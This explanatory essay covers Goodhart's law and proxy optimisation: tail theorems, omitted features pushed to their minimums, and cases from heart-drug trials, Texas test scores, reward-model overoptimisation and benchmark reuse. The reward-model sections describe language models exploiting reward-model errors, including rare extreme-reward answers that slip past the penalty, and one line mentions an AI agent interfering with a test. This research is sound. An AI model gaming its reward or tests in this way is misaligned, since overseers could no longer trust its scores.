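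Developers often train a *reward model* on human judgements, use it to score a language model's answers, and adjust the language model to score higher. To keep the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model, they also penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not help when the reward has a heavy tail. An answer with a reward of 10,000, given once in a thousand times, adds 10 to the average reward. An answer with a reward of 10 million, given once in a million times, adds the same amount but changes the model's behaviour much less. A model that gave rarer answers with more extreme rewards could therefore reach any average reward with almost no penalty, while its answers were on average no better than before.

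Kwa and colleagues then examined the tails of the reward distributions of two reward models, both small by current standards, by scoring tens of thousands of random strings and ordinary model outputs. The rewards looked light-tailed in most tests, and one test was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, because a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error. But the theorem that guarantees good results also assumes that error and goal are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

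### When bad outcomes have the biggest errors

As long as a proxy's error is independent of the goal, selecting everything that scores above a cut-off gives an expected goal value at least as high as choosing at random. A record with a higher goal value can pass the cut-off with a smaller error, so it is at least as likely to be selected. Selection can do worse than choosing at random if the error depends on the goal.

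*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model answers a question in one of three ways. It gives a good answer (true acceptability 0.9) 49% of the time, a passable one (0.6) 49% of the time and a poor one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to something irrelevant, on which the poor answer does best. The rewards for the three answers are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. Across the model's ordinary answers, reward and acceptability are strongly correlated (0.88). But a model that maximises the reward will give the poor answer every time, which lowers average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.4.

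El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that selecting for high proxy scores can make the expected goal value fall without limit. In their worst case, the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, so it looks equally harmless everywhere, but its tail is heavier where the goal value is lower. As the cut-off rises, the top scores therefore come increasingly from terrible outcomes.

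El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a less artificial case, in which an algorithm recommends content to a user. Each item is a number, and the user is happiest with items close to their current taste, which starts at 0.2 and drifts towards whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose an algorithm underestimates this drift because it gives the user's original taste the weight of 50 past items, when the true weight is 5. They tried 100,000 versions of the algorithm that differed in how strongly they reacted to feedback, and found a correlation of 0.8 between measure and goal. The version that did best on the measure scored 61,099 on it but only 986 on the goal, when the best available goal score was 56,539. They don't claim that this is compelling evidence about real recommendation systems, but it shows how one wrong assumption about users can lead to the selection of a very poor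 algorithm even when the measure and the goal are highly correlated.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically, and change some of the terms. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing the measure further is useless and *strong* when it is harmful, and they judged this by the correlation among top scorers. The later paper judges mainly by what happens to the goal:

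- In the *benign* form, the correlation fades but the goal still reaches its maximum.
- In the *weak* form, the goal gets stuck somewhere below its maximum.
- In the *strong* form, the goal falls to its minimum.

The change is an improvement, because a fading correlation is no reason to stop optimising the proxy if the goal is still rising. It reclassifies the case of two independent normals from weak to benign. It also reclassifies a power-law error with a bounded goal from strong to weak, since the goal ends at its ordinary average rather than its minimum.

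Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence between the goal and the error does little harm when the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25. If they are independent, raising the cut-off by one point eventually adds 0.8 points to the expected goal value. If their covariance is 0.25, so that good outcomes tend to have high errors, it adds 0.71 points. If their covariance is −0.25, it adds a full point.

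In one constructed example of the strong form, the error is heavy-tailed, and large errors occur mainly when the goal value is close to its minimum of zero. Here a *lighter* tail is worse. For one tail setting, raising the cut-off tenfold divides the expected goal value by 100; for a somewhat lighter tail, it divides it by 1,000. This is because an error of a given size is more exceptional in this example when the tail is lighter, and it takes a lower goal value to produce it. So the rule that light tails are safe depends on how the goal and error are connected, which is usually unknown.

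In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from the tail results that there should be a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. Their reasons are that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will begin to do harm, and that severe failure under strong optimisation is plausibly the default. The example with one inflated record in a thousand shows how hard it is to find the breaking point. There is much less support for treating severe failure as the default, because the same body of theorems includes benign cases and no one has measured how goal and error depend on each other in general-purpose AI systems.

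### What the proxy leaves out

The discussion so far has treated the gap between proxy and goal as error. The problem with AnthonyMouse's spacecraft is different, because even a perfectly accurate measure of its speed can leave out the passengers. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on independent errors, distinguishes its subject from the older worry that optimising for one thing uses up what another needs. This worry has a simple mathematical form.

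Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world by a list of features that a person cares about. More of any feature is better, other things being equal. But every feature uses resources, which are limited, so at some point having more of one means having less of another. Each feature also has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy that counts only some of the features, and the machine changes the world to increase that proxy.

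One example is a website that ranks posts for its users. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. Wellbeing is very hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value. If community wellbeing were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy, because the proxy omits wellbeing. Spending those resources on revenue would then raise the proxy, so the machine would not have settled on that state. The same argument applies to every omitted feature, however much people value it and however little the proxy would gain.

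If the floors in the website example are all zero, the best possible state has 5 of each feature, for a total of 20. The state that maximises the proxy has about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement, no diversity and no wellbeing, for a total of about 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the total rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two of the four features the proxy contains.

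The argument assumes that the features compete for something, but not that the machine errs, cheats or is hostile to the omitted features. If keeping an omitted feature took nothing from the others, the machine would gain nothing by destroying it. The machine must also control the omitted features and be able to keep optimising until it can't improve the proxy any further. The theorem covers only a proxy that stays fixed throughout.

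The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the result also applies to proxies that only correlate with the goal. The proof assumes that the proxy increases with the features it counts, but doesn't assume this of the goal. Suppose people care only about *x* but reward *y* because the two have tended to go together. If *x* and *y* compete for resources, maximising *y* pushes *x* to its minimum. This is one explanation of why a correlation can disappear once people start optimising the proxy.

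### When the end is worse than the beginning

Pushing omitted features to their lowest values does not necessarily harm the goal. Suppose the goal is *x* + 2*y*, the proxy is *y*, neither *x* nor *y* can go below zero, and *x* + *y* can be at most 5. Maximising the proxy gives *y* = 5 and *x* = 0. This also maximises the goal, because a unit of *y* uses as much of the shared limit as a unit of *x* but adds twice as much to the goal. The theorem therefore requires a further condition to imply that anyone is harmed.

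Neth uses another example to look for that condition. Someone cares equally about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, so the goal is *x* + *y*. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone. Neither feature can go below zero, and the resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

which makes each extra unit of a feature cost twice as much as the one before. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a goal value of 6.64.

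Suppose the optimiser starts at (3, 3), where the goal value is 6. This point uses 8 + 8 = 16 units of resources, which leaves 4 to spare. If the optimiser uses those first, it can raise *x* to about 3.58 without changing *y*, and the goal value rises to 6.58. After that it has to trade beauty for happiness. The goal value falls to 6 at (4, 2), to 5.17 at about (4.17, 1), and to 4.25 when no beauty is left. Each unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the last. Reducing beauty from 3 to 2 adds 0.42 units of happiness, while reducing it from 1 to 0 adds only 0.08. The proxy rises at every step, so it does not reveal the fall in the goal value.

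If the optimiser instead starts at (2, 2), the goal value is initially 4. With beauty held at 2, happiness can rise to 4 and the goal value to 6. From there the path is the same as before and ends at a goal value of 4.25. The optimiser has overshot badly, but the result is still slightly better than the start.

A more capable optimiser gets further along the path. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result in a different model and calls it Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer gives about what they want, maximising some proxy will improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy will cause a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an astronomical amount of information. Experiments with reward models have also found that results first improve and then get worse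 as the proxy is optimised further.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have their own condition for harm, which Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any goal value, the states that reach at least that value within the resource limit, ignoring the floors, form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or lowers the goal below that value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds exactly when, for every proxy that omits something, a low enough floor on an omitted feature makes optimisation end with an arbitrarily low goal value. In the example with happiness and beauty, moving the floor for beauty from 0 to −10 would lower the final goal value from 4.25 to about −5.7.

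Neth finds this condition too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it establishes only what would happen if the floors were low enough. In the example, compactness holds whether we start from (3, 3) or (2, 2), but from (2, 2) the optimiser does no net harm because beauty can't fall below zero.

The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any goal that has a limit to how bad things can get. We can replace *x* + *y* with a function that rises with *x* + *y* but stays between 0 and 1. This function ranks every state as before, so the best state and the path from (3, 3) to a worse end are unchanged. But every state within the resource limit now has a goal value of at least 0, and the set of those states is unbounded once the floors are ignored, so compactness fails even though only the scale for expressing the harm has changed.

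Neth proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* is met when every state that is best for the goal has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy puts all omitted features at their floors, so under this condition it cannot reach a best state. The condition holds in the example, where the best state includes 3.32 units of beauty. It fails for the goal *x* + 2*y*, where the best state has no *x*.

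Missing the best state is a minor problem, since people hardly ever reach it anyway. *Actual Balance* is a condition that compares outcomes with the present instead. It holds when some omitted feature is above its floor now and every achievable state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than when they started. The condition holds from (3, 3), where the present value is 6, because no state without beauty has a value above 4.25. It fails from (2, 2), where the present value is only 4, because a state without beauty can reach 4.25.

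The two conditions correspond to two kinds of loss. Neth's "ideal proxy loss" is the value of the best state minus the value of the proxy's final state, which here is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Finding out how to pursue the whole goal would be worthwhile if it used up less than 2.4 in value. The "actual proxy loss" is the value of the starting point minus the value of the final state. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2).

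These conditions also assume less about the goal than Compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only a fact about which states are best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states. Someone who agrees with Alexandrova that a person's wellbeing is not a number can still accept that the person's life would be worse without friends.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. Under this condition, reducing an omitted feature to its minimum would make things worse than they are now, and the theorem adds that the optimiser will reduce it that far. Neth defends the condition with the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. The significance of the department's papers is not at its minimum today, and if it were, no number of papers would make up for it. This is plausible for a decent department, but less so for one that publishes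 almost nothing, which might gain from the pressure to publish even if the papers were poor.

The result also covers only the long run. It doesn't establish how long the goal will keep rising, or whether it will rise at all, because an optimiser can start trading away beauty before it has used up its spare resources. To stop in time, or to tell whether they were starting from (3, 3) or (2, 2), someone would need to know how much of the omitted feature they had, and often it was left out because it was hard to measure.

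## What happened when proxies were pushed hard and the true outcome was checked?

The theorems show how a proxy can fail, but not how often real proxies do. Finding that out requires optimizing a proxy and measuring the true outcome separately. Researchers have done this in medicine, schools and machine learning, and the harm they found ranged from extra deaths to almost none.

### Heart drugs

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Cardiologists knew that these patients were more likely than others to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the beats, so they expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s. The extra beats were a proxy for the goal, which was survival.

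*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, reports that the patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable monitor. The investigators first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, choosing from encainide, flecainide and moricizine. They found one for 1,727 (75%) of the 2,309 patients recruited by the end of March 1989. These patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. A drug had therefore already improved the proxy in every patient in the comparison.

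The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch, a digest of medical research.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not the heart | 3 | 5 |
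| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. By the final counts, the drugs increased arrhythmic deaths about 2.6 times. The review's figure of 3.6 times matches the preliminary results of 1989, which also counted some non-fatal cardiac arrests. Fainting, new heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for these would have had no warning.

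In 1991 the investigators still did not know how the drugs killed people. The extra heartbeats may have been a sign of heart damage rather than a cause of death, or the drugs may have done other harm that outweighed the benefit of suppressing the extra beats. Either would be a case of causal Goodhart, in which intervening on a proxy breaks its link with the goal.

The trial's result is firm for these drugs in these patients. The review argues that doctors have wrongly extended it to other kinds of heart disease, for which there is no direct evidence. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators continued testing moricizine in a second trial, CAST-II, and tried to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias. CAST-II also ended early, with no sign that the drug prolonged life.

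*Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines a smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, which had a similar result. Six weeks after a suspected heart attack, 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. Yet among those still available for monitoring, only 2 of 24 on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent. The proxy did not reflect the deaths because arrhythmias could be recorded only in patients who were still alive.

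Blood pressure has been a far more reliable proxy for the risk of stroke. Randomised trials of several types of drug have found that each 10 mmHg reduction in blood pressure prevents roughly a quarter of strokes. Since these drugs work in different ways and have different side effects, their similar results suggest that the lower pressure itself prevents the strokes. Before CAST, there was no such trial evidence for suppressing extra heartbeats.

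### Test scores in Texas

Starting in 1994, Texas used the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to test pupils in seven grades in reading and mathematics. Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and sometimes how much they were paid. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, a RAND study by Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), compared these gains with the state's results on the federal National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). NAEP tests a sample of pupils in the same two subjects and doesn't report scores for individual pupils or schools, so teachers gain nothing by coaching for it. The study expressed each gain as an effect size, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

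Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. On TAAS the gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49, and black and Hispanic pupils gained the most. A gain of 0.15 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile of the old distribution to about the 56th, while a gain of 0.49 would move her to about the 69th.

The two tests also gave different results on racial inequality. In 1998 the gap between white and black fourth-graders in reading was one standard deviation on NAEP, slightly larger than in 1994. On TAAS it was about half as large and shrinking quickly. An official who looked only at TAAS would have concluded that Texas was closing a gap that, according to NAEP, had grown slightly.

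Some of the improvement was real. Fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by between 0.25 and 0.43 from 1992 to 1996, well above the national gain, although TAAS scores rose even more over a similar period. In the other two comparisons that NAEP allowed, Texas improved about as much as the rest of the country. TAAS greatly overstated progress in Texas, but reading and mathematics did not get worse, whereas survival did in CAST. Learning in other subjects may have suffered because preparing for TAAS took time from them, but Klein and colleagues did not measure this.

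They suspected narrow test preparation. Texas published the questions after each test, and the next year's looked much the same, so pupils could practise the format. The Texas comparison resembles Harold Gulliksen's coaching check, but nobody recorded who had been coached or how. Evidence from Kentucky gives their suspicion some support. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found that teachers credited the first gains on the state's new test much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

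Alternatively, TAAS may have followed the Texas curriculum more closely than NAEP did, so that pupils really had learned more of what Texas wanted them to learn. Klein and colleagues doubted that reading and mathematics in Texas could be so different from elsewhere. NAEP is also only a proxy, though one under much less pressure.

Klein and colleagues also studied about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, who took TAAS in 1997 and three other tests a few weeks later. Among individual pupils, TAAS scores correlated with the other tests at between 0.42 and 0.53, only a little less than the other tests did with one another. But when they compared school averages, the other tests correlated with one another at 0.71 or more, while their correlations with TAAS ranged from −0.07 to 0.21. TAAS scores were therefore a tolerable guide to which pupils were doing well, but they gave almost no indication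 of which schools were. With only 20 schools, though, an observed correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true one of about 0.5, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from these schools.

Another RAND team had praised Texas's NAEP results a few months earlier, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* reviewed the apparent conflict. The two teams mostly asked different questions. The earlier team compared states after adjusting for their pupils' backgrounds, and a state can do well in that comparison even if scores on its own test overstate how fast it is improving.

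### Reward models

Language models allow a more controlled experiment, because researchers can increase the optimisation pressure in small steps and record what happens at each one. Measuring the outcome properly would take a huge number of human judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a larger reward model, called the *gold reward model*, as a stand-in for true human judgement. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers and chose the better one in each. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these comparisons to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

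They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning uses the proxy's scores to adjust the language model itself. In both cases the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is *overoptimisation*, which means raising a proxy past the point where results on the goal start to get worse.

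Two curves fitted the gold score, R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the model's original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. R is zero when d is zero. α reflects how much the gold score gains from moving the answers at all, and β reflects how quickly those gains wear off. Both depend on the optimisation method and the reward model.

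For best-of-n, the distance follows directly from *n*, since the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25, values chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Choosing the best of 4 answers gives a gold score of 0.64, and the best of 16 gives 0.90. The score peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers, then falls to 0.95 by 1,000 answers and to 0.66 by 60,000, barely better than the best of 4. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gradually after its peak, returning to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n.

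Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. They found the reinforcement-learning formula by trial and error, and it is probably wrong very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so their gains lasted longer. More training data helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance, so the larger one did not overoptimise sooner, but Gao and colleagues tried only those two sizes. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original answers worked like stopping early, and gave no better gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues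 warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and independent normal errors would only have slowed the score's rise. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. Heavy tails could also explain the fall, but the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined mostly had light tails, which makes it more likely that the errors depended on the quality of the answers.

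The outcome in this experiment was a model's score. The gold model had the same basic design as the proxies, and its labels were perfectly consistent, unlike people's. Its score was also correct by definition, so the experiment could not detect answers that only look good to a human judge. The experiment showed that optimising against a copy of a judge eventually lowers the judge's own score, but the distances at which this happened may not carry over to people. The proxies also stayed fixed, whereas developers often retrain theirs on new judgements.

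*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curve to methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences between answers, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the typical error of a quadratic alternative. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Another language model, GPT-4, judged the answers, so the study again used a stand-in for the true outcome.

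### Reusing the same test

Machine-learning researchers had long worried about a milder version of this problem. They develop a model on one set of examples and test it on another, using the test score as a proxy for how well the model would do on new examples of the same kind. If thousands of researchers keep whatever scores best on the same test, they may end up with models that suit the examples in that test better than new ones.

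Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. They made new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, with 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, and ran old and new models on them.

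Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking hardly changed, and the models that had improved most on the old test had also improved on the new one. On ImageNet the relationship was close to

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

so a model that scored 60% on the old test would get about 46% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would get about 69%. The 20-point lead became a lead of 22 points. On CIFAR-10 each point gained on the old test was worth about 1.7 on the new one. Some of that is to be expected on a harder test, because the old scores were crowded near 100%. Still, if researchers had mainly been fitting the old images, the later models' lead should have shrunk.

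Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. Like the original ImageNet project, they paid online workers to pick out the photographs that showed a given object. Average accuracy on a test set of the images that workers picked most often was 2.1 points higher than on the old test. It was 11.8 points lower on their main set, which they had matched to the original by how often workers picked the images. Every image was correctly labelled, so the choice of which correct images to include could move accuracy by about 14 points. The matching was meant to remove differences in selection, so this doesn't prove that they caused the whole drop. Recht and colleagues also admit that reuse of the old test could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, without changing the ranking.

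The data science platform Kaggle provides a cleaner test. Contestants submit predictions for a whole test set, but until the competition ends they see only their score on the public part of it. Their score on the rest, the private part, decides the winner. Kaggle normally divides the examples at random, so neither part should be harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

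Of the 120 Kaggle competitions, 34 scored submissions by accuracy, and in all but one of these the public and private scores were close. The average difference was within two points in most competitions, and the private score was higher about as often as it was lower. The largest competition had more than 35,000 submissions and showed no large difference. Five competitions had bigger gaps, but the data in one had not been split properly, and the others had very small test sets or, in one case, recordings from only seven people. The other 86 competitions used different scores and had similar results, although Kaggle's data did not allow as careful an analysis.

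There were some signs of the expected damage. Gaps too large to be due to chance were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first attempt, as repeated reuse would produce. In one popular competition, the leaders' public scores were too high, but only by about one point. Roelofs and colleagues did not study changes in rank, because leading entries are often almost tied and a little luck can reorder them, but they concluded that reuse had not undermined judgements about which submissions were among the best.

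Other evidence mostly agrees. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores generally move together over a competition, though with considerable variation. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) cited numerous complaints on Kaggle's forums about inflated public scores, but reading such complaints can make a problem seem more common than it is. In *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a leaderboard for search systems, the entry ranked first on public queries would be expected to come third or fourth on private ones, depending on the scoring rule. But there were only 45 private queries, compared with 5,793 public ones.

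The size of the test explains much of this. Suppose 10,000 equally good models each have a 50% chance of getting any question right, independently of one another. On a test of 100 questions, luck alone would put the best score about 19 percentage points above the model's true level, but on a test of 10,000 questions it would add only about 2. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. This kind of luck is a light-tailed error that shrinks as the test gets longer, whereas a reward model's error can keep growing as the answers become stranger.

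Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set, but some important tests are much smaller. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which also discusses how to run such competitions. The organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

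These results are about people choosing among models by their scores. They are less reassuring when the test questions have leaked into a model's training data, as probably happened with the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, or when an AI agent can interfere with the test.

### How the cases were chosen

CAST is famous because its result was a shock, and proxies that work as intended seldom get as much attention. It is now a stock example in the philosophy of medicine. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, writers in that field usually take it to show that statistical evidence is better than reasoning about mechanisms.

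Suppose organisations put 1,000 proxies under heavy pressure and 50 fail badly. If someone writes up 40% of the failures but only 1% of the successes, readers will hear of 20 failures and about 10 successes. They may conclude that two in three proxies fail badly, when the true figure is one in 20.

The studies were not chosen at random either. Klein and colleagues studied Texas because its gains were extraordinarily large and because they had noticed something odd in the 20 schools. Gao and colleagues kept optimising until the gold score fell, which was the right way to find the shape of the curve, but we can't tell from their study how often developers go that far.

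Some failures also go unnoticed. A doctor with 50 patients like those in CAST would have expected about two deaths in 10 months without the drugs and about four with them, and could easily have attributed the difference to bad luck. The lorcainide trial dates from 1980, but its researchers did not publish it until 1993, after the drug had been abandoned for commercial reasons. The known cases therefore leave out hidden failures as well as ordinary successes. There are probably many more of the successes, but we can't work out the true failure rate from the known cases.

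To estimate how often proxies fail under pressure, researchers would have to choose the proxies before knowing how they turned out, for example by taking every indicator that a health service tied to payment in a given year. For each one, they would need an outcome measure that the people under pressure could not influence, a record of how strong that pressure was, and a comparison group to show what would have happened without it. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as failure. The Texas scores exaggerated real progress, the ImageNet scores were too high but ranked the models well, and the heart drugs killed people, so a single failure rate covering all three would mean little.

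Roelofs and colleagues come closest to this. They chose competitions by popularity and scoring method, not by whether anyone had complained, and they reported the exceptions. But the public and private questions in these competitions normally came from the same pool, so the proxy differed from the outcome only through random sampling. A hospital's waiting time and its patients' health are different kinds of things, so the low failure rate on Kaggle is no evidence that a waiting-time target would improve patients' health.

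## In what sense do tests constrain software without proving it correct?

godelski's argument for proxies ends with a comparison to software tests, which can miss bugs and still narrow down where the bugs might be. The best-known remark about what tests miss comes from a Dutch computer scientist. Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, wrote that people can use program testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

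His example was a circuit in a computer at his university, which multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. One multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, but trying all 2^54 possible pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and even a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 585 years. Dijkstra pointed out that the circuit would perform hardly any of the possible multiplications in its working life. Its users still needed all the possible results to be right, because nobody knew in advance which multiplications would come up.

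Dijkstra's remark is false as a universal rule. A function of a single 32-bit integer has only about 4.3 billion inputs, and the same computer could test them all in under five seconds. The newsletter post *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* mentions such cases and adds that a test does rule out a bug on the input it tries. Dijkstra had in mind a tester who sees only the program's inputs and outputs. He thought that demonstrating correctness convincingly would require looking inside the program.

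### What a passed test rules out

Suppose a burglar alarm has three yes/no inputs: whether it is armed, whether the door is open and whether the window is open. It should sound when it is armed and either the door or the window is open. The inputs can combine in eight ways, and a program has to answer yes or no to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible functions. A test checks the answer for one combination, and only 128 of the functions pass it. Testing a second combination leaves 64, and testing six different combinations leaves four.

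The tests cut the candidates from 256 to four, but those four include every possible way of answering the two untested combinations. For either combination, two of the four sound the alarm and two stay silent, the same even split as before testing. A tester therefore can't learn anything about the inputs she hasn't tried by counting alone, however many functions she has eliminated.

To learn about those inputs, she has to combine the tests with some knowledge of the program, which is the kind of help Dijkstra expected from looking inside it. Suppose she reads the code and sees that arming the alarm or opening something can never silence it. Only 20 of the 256 functions have that property, and four tests are now enough to find the right one. If the alarm sounds when armed with only the door open, and again with only the window open, it must also sound with both open. If it stays silent when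 disarmed with both open, it must stay silent in every other disarmed state. The fourth test is to arm it with everything closed.

Programmers rely on assumptions like this all the time, usually without checking them. If a program numbers its first thousand messages correctly, they naturally expect it to number the rest correctly. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), a post by the cryptographic auditing firm Symbolic Software, describes a counter in the encryption library hpke-rs that breaks this assumption. The counter has 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion messages it silently returns to zero and the program starts reusing numbers that must never repeat.

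### Estimating how often a program fails

Users may care more about how often they will run into a bug than about whether a program has any. Testers can estimate this by random testing, without any knowledge of the code. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 inputs at random from real use and the program handles all of them correctly. If it failed on 0.1% of real inputs, the chance of 3,000 passes would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. She can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

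A service that handles a million requests a day could satisfy this bound and still fail on nearly 1,000 of them every day. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the tester would need about three million clean tests. An average rate can also hide failures that happen all at once. A calendar program that fails only on 29 February would fail for every user that day, but that is only one date in 1,461, or 0.07%. A test of 3,000 random dates would miss the bug about 13% of the time.

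The problem is worse for large programs. Dijkstra observed that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the probability that the whole program is correct is something like p^N. With 1,000 components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, that probability is about 37%.

The bound also depends on how the tester chose the inputs. Suppose a lender tests its mortgage software on 3,000 payments due this year, and the software mishandles every date after January 2038. All 3,000 tests pass, although every new 25-year mortgage runs past that date. The calculated bound is still 0.1%, but it applies only to payments like the ones the lender tested. It also doesn't hold if an attacker looks for an input that fails and sends it repeatedly, or if the programmer wrote the program to pass those particular tests.

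### Deciding what counts as a right answer

A tester also needs a way to tell whether the output is right. This is called the *test oracle*, and finding a good one is often harder than finding inputs. To test Dijkstra's multiplier, someone has to get the correct products from somewhere else, such as a clerk or a second machine, which may have the same fault as the first. The simplest oracle checks only whether the program crashed, so it passes any program that gives a wrong answer without crashing. For a program that summarises documents, the oracle is usually somebody's judgement of whether the summary is good, and that judgement is itself a measure whose construct validity has to be established.

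A *regression test* takes its oracle from a past mistake. When a user reports that the calendar fails on 29 February, the programmer fixes the bug and permanently adds that date, with the correct result, to the tests. If a later change brings the bug back, the test fails before users see it. The collection grows with experience, but it samples the bugs people have noticed rather than real use, so passing 3,000 regression tests doesn't support the 0.1% bound.

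godelski's remark that a programmer cannot write a test for a bug she doesn't know about fits regression tests well. It doesn't fit *property-based testing*, where she states a property that should hold for every input and a tool generates inputs to look for exceptions. For a sorting program, she might require the output to be in order. The tool can then try thousands of random lists, including kinds she would never have thought of, and she doesn't have to work out the right answer for each.

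She does have to think of the right properties. A program that always returned an empty list would pass her test, because an empty list is in order. The test omits a feature, the items themselves, so she also needs to require that the output contains exactly the same items as the input.

### Measuring the tests

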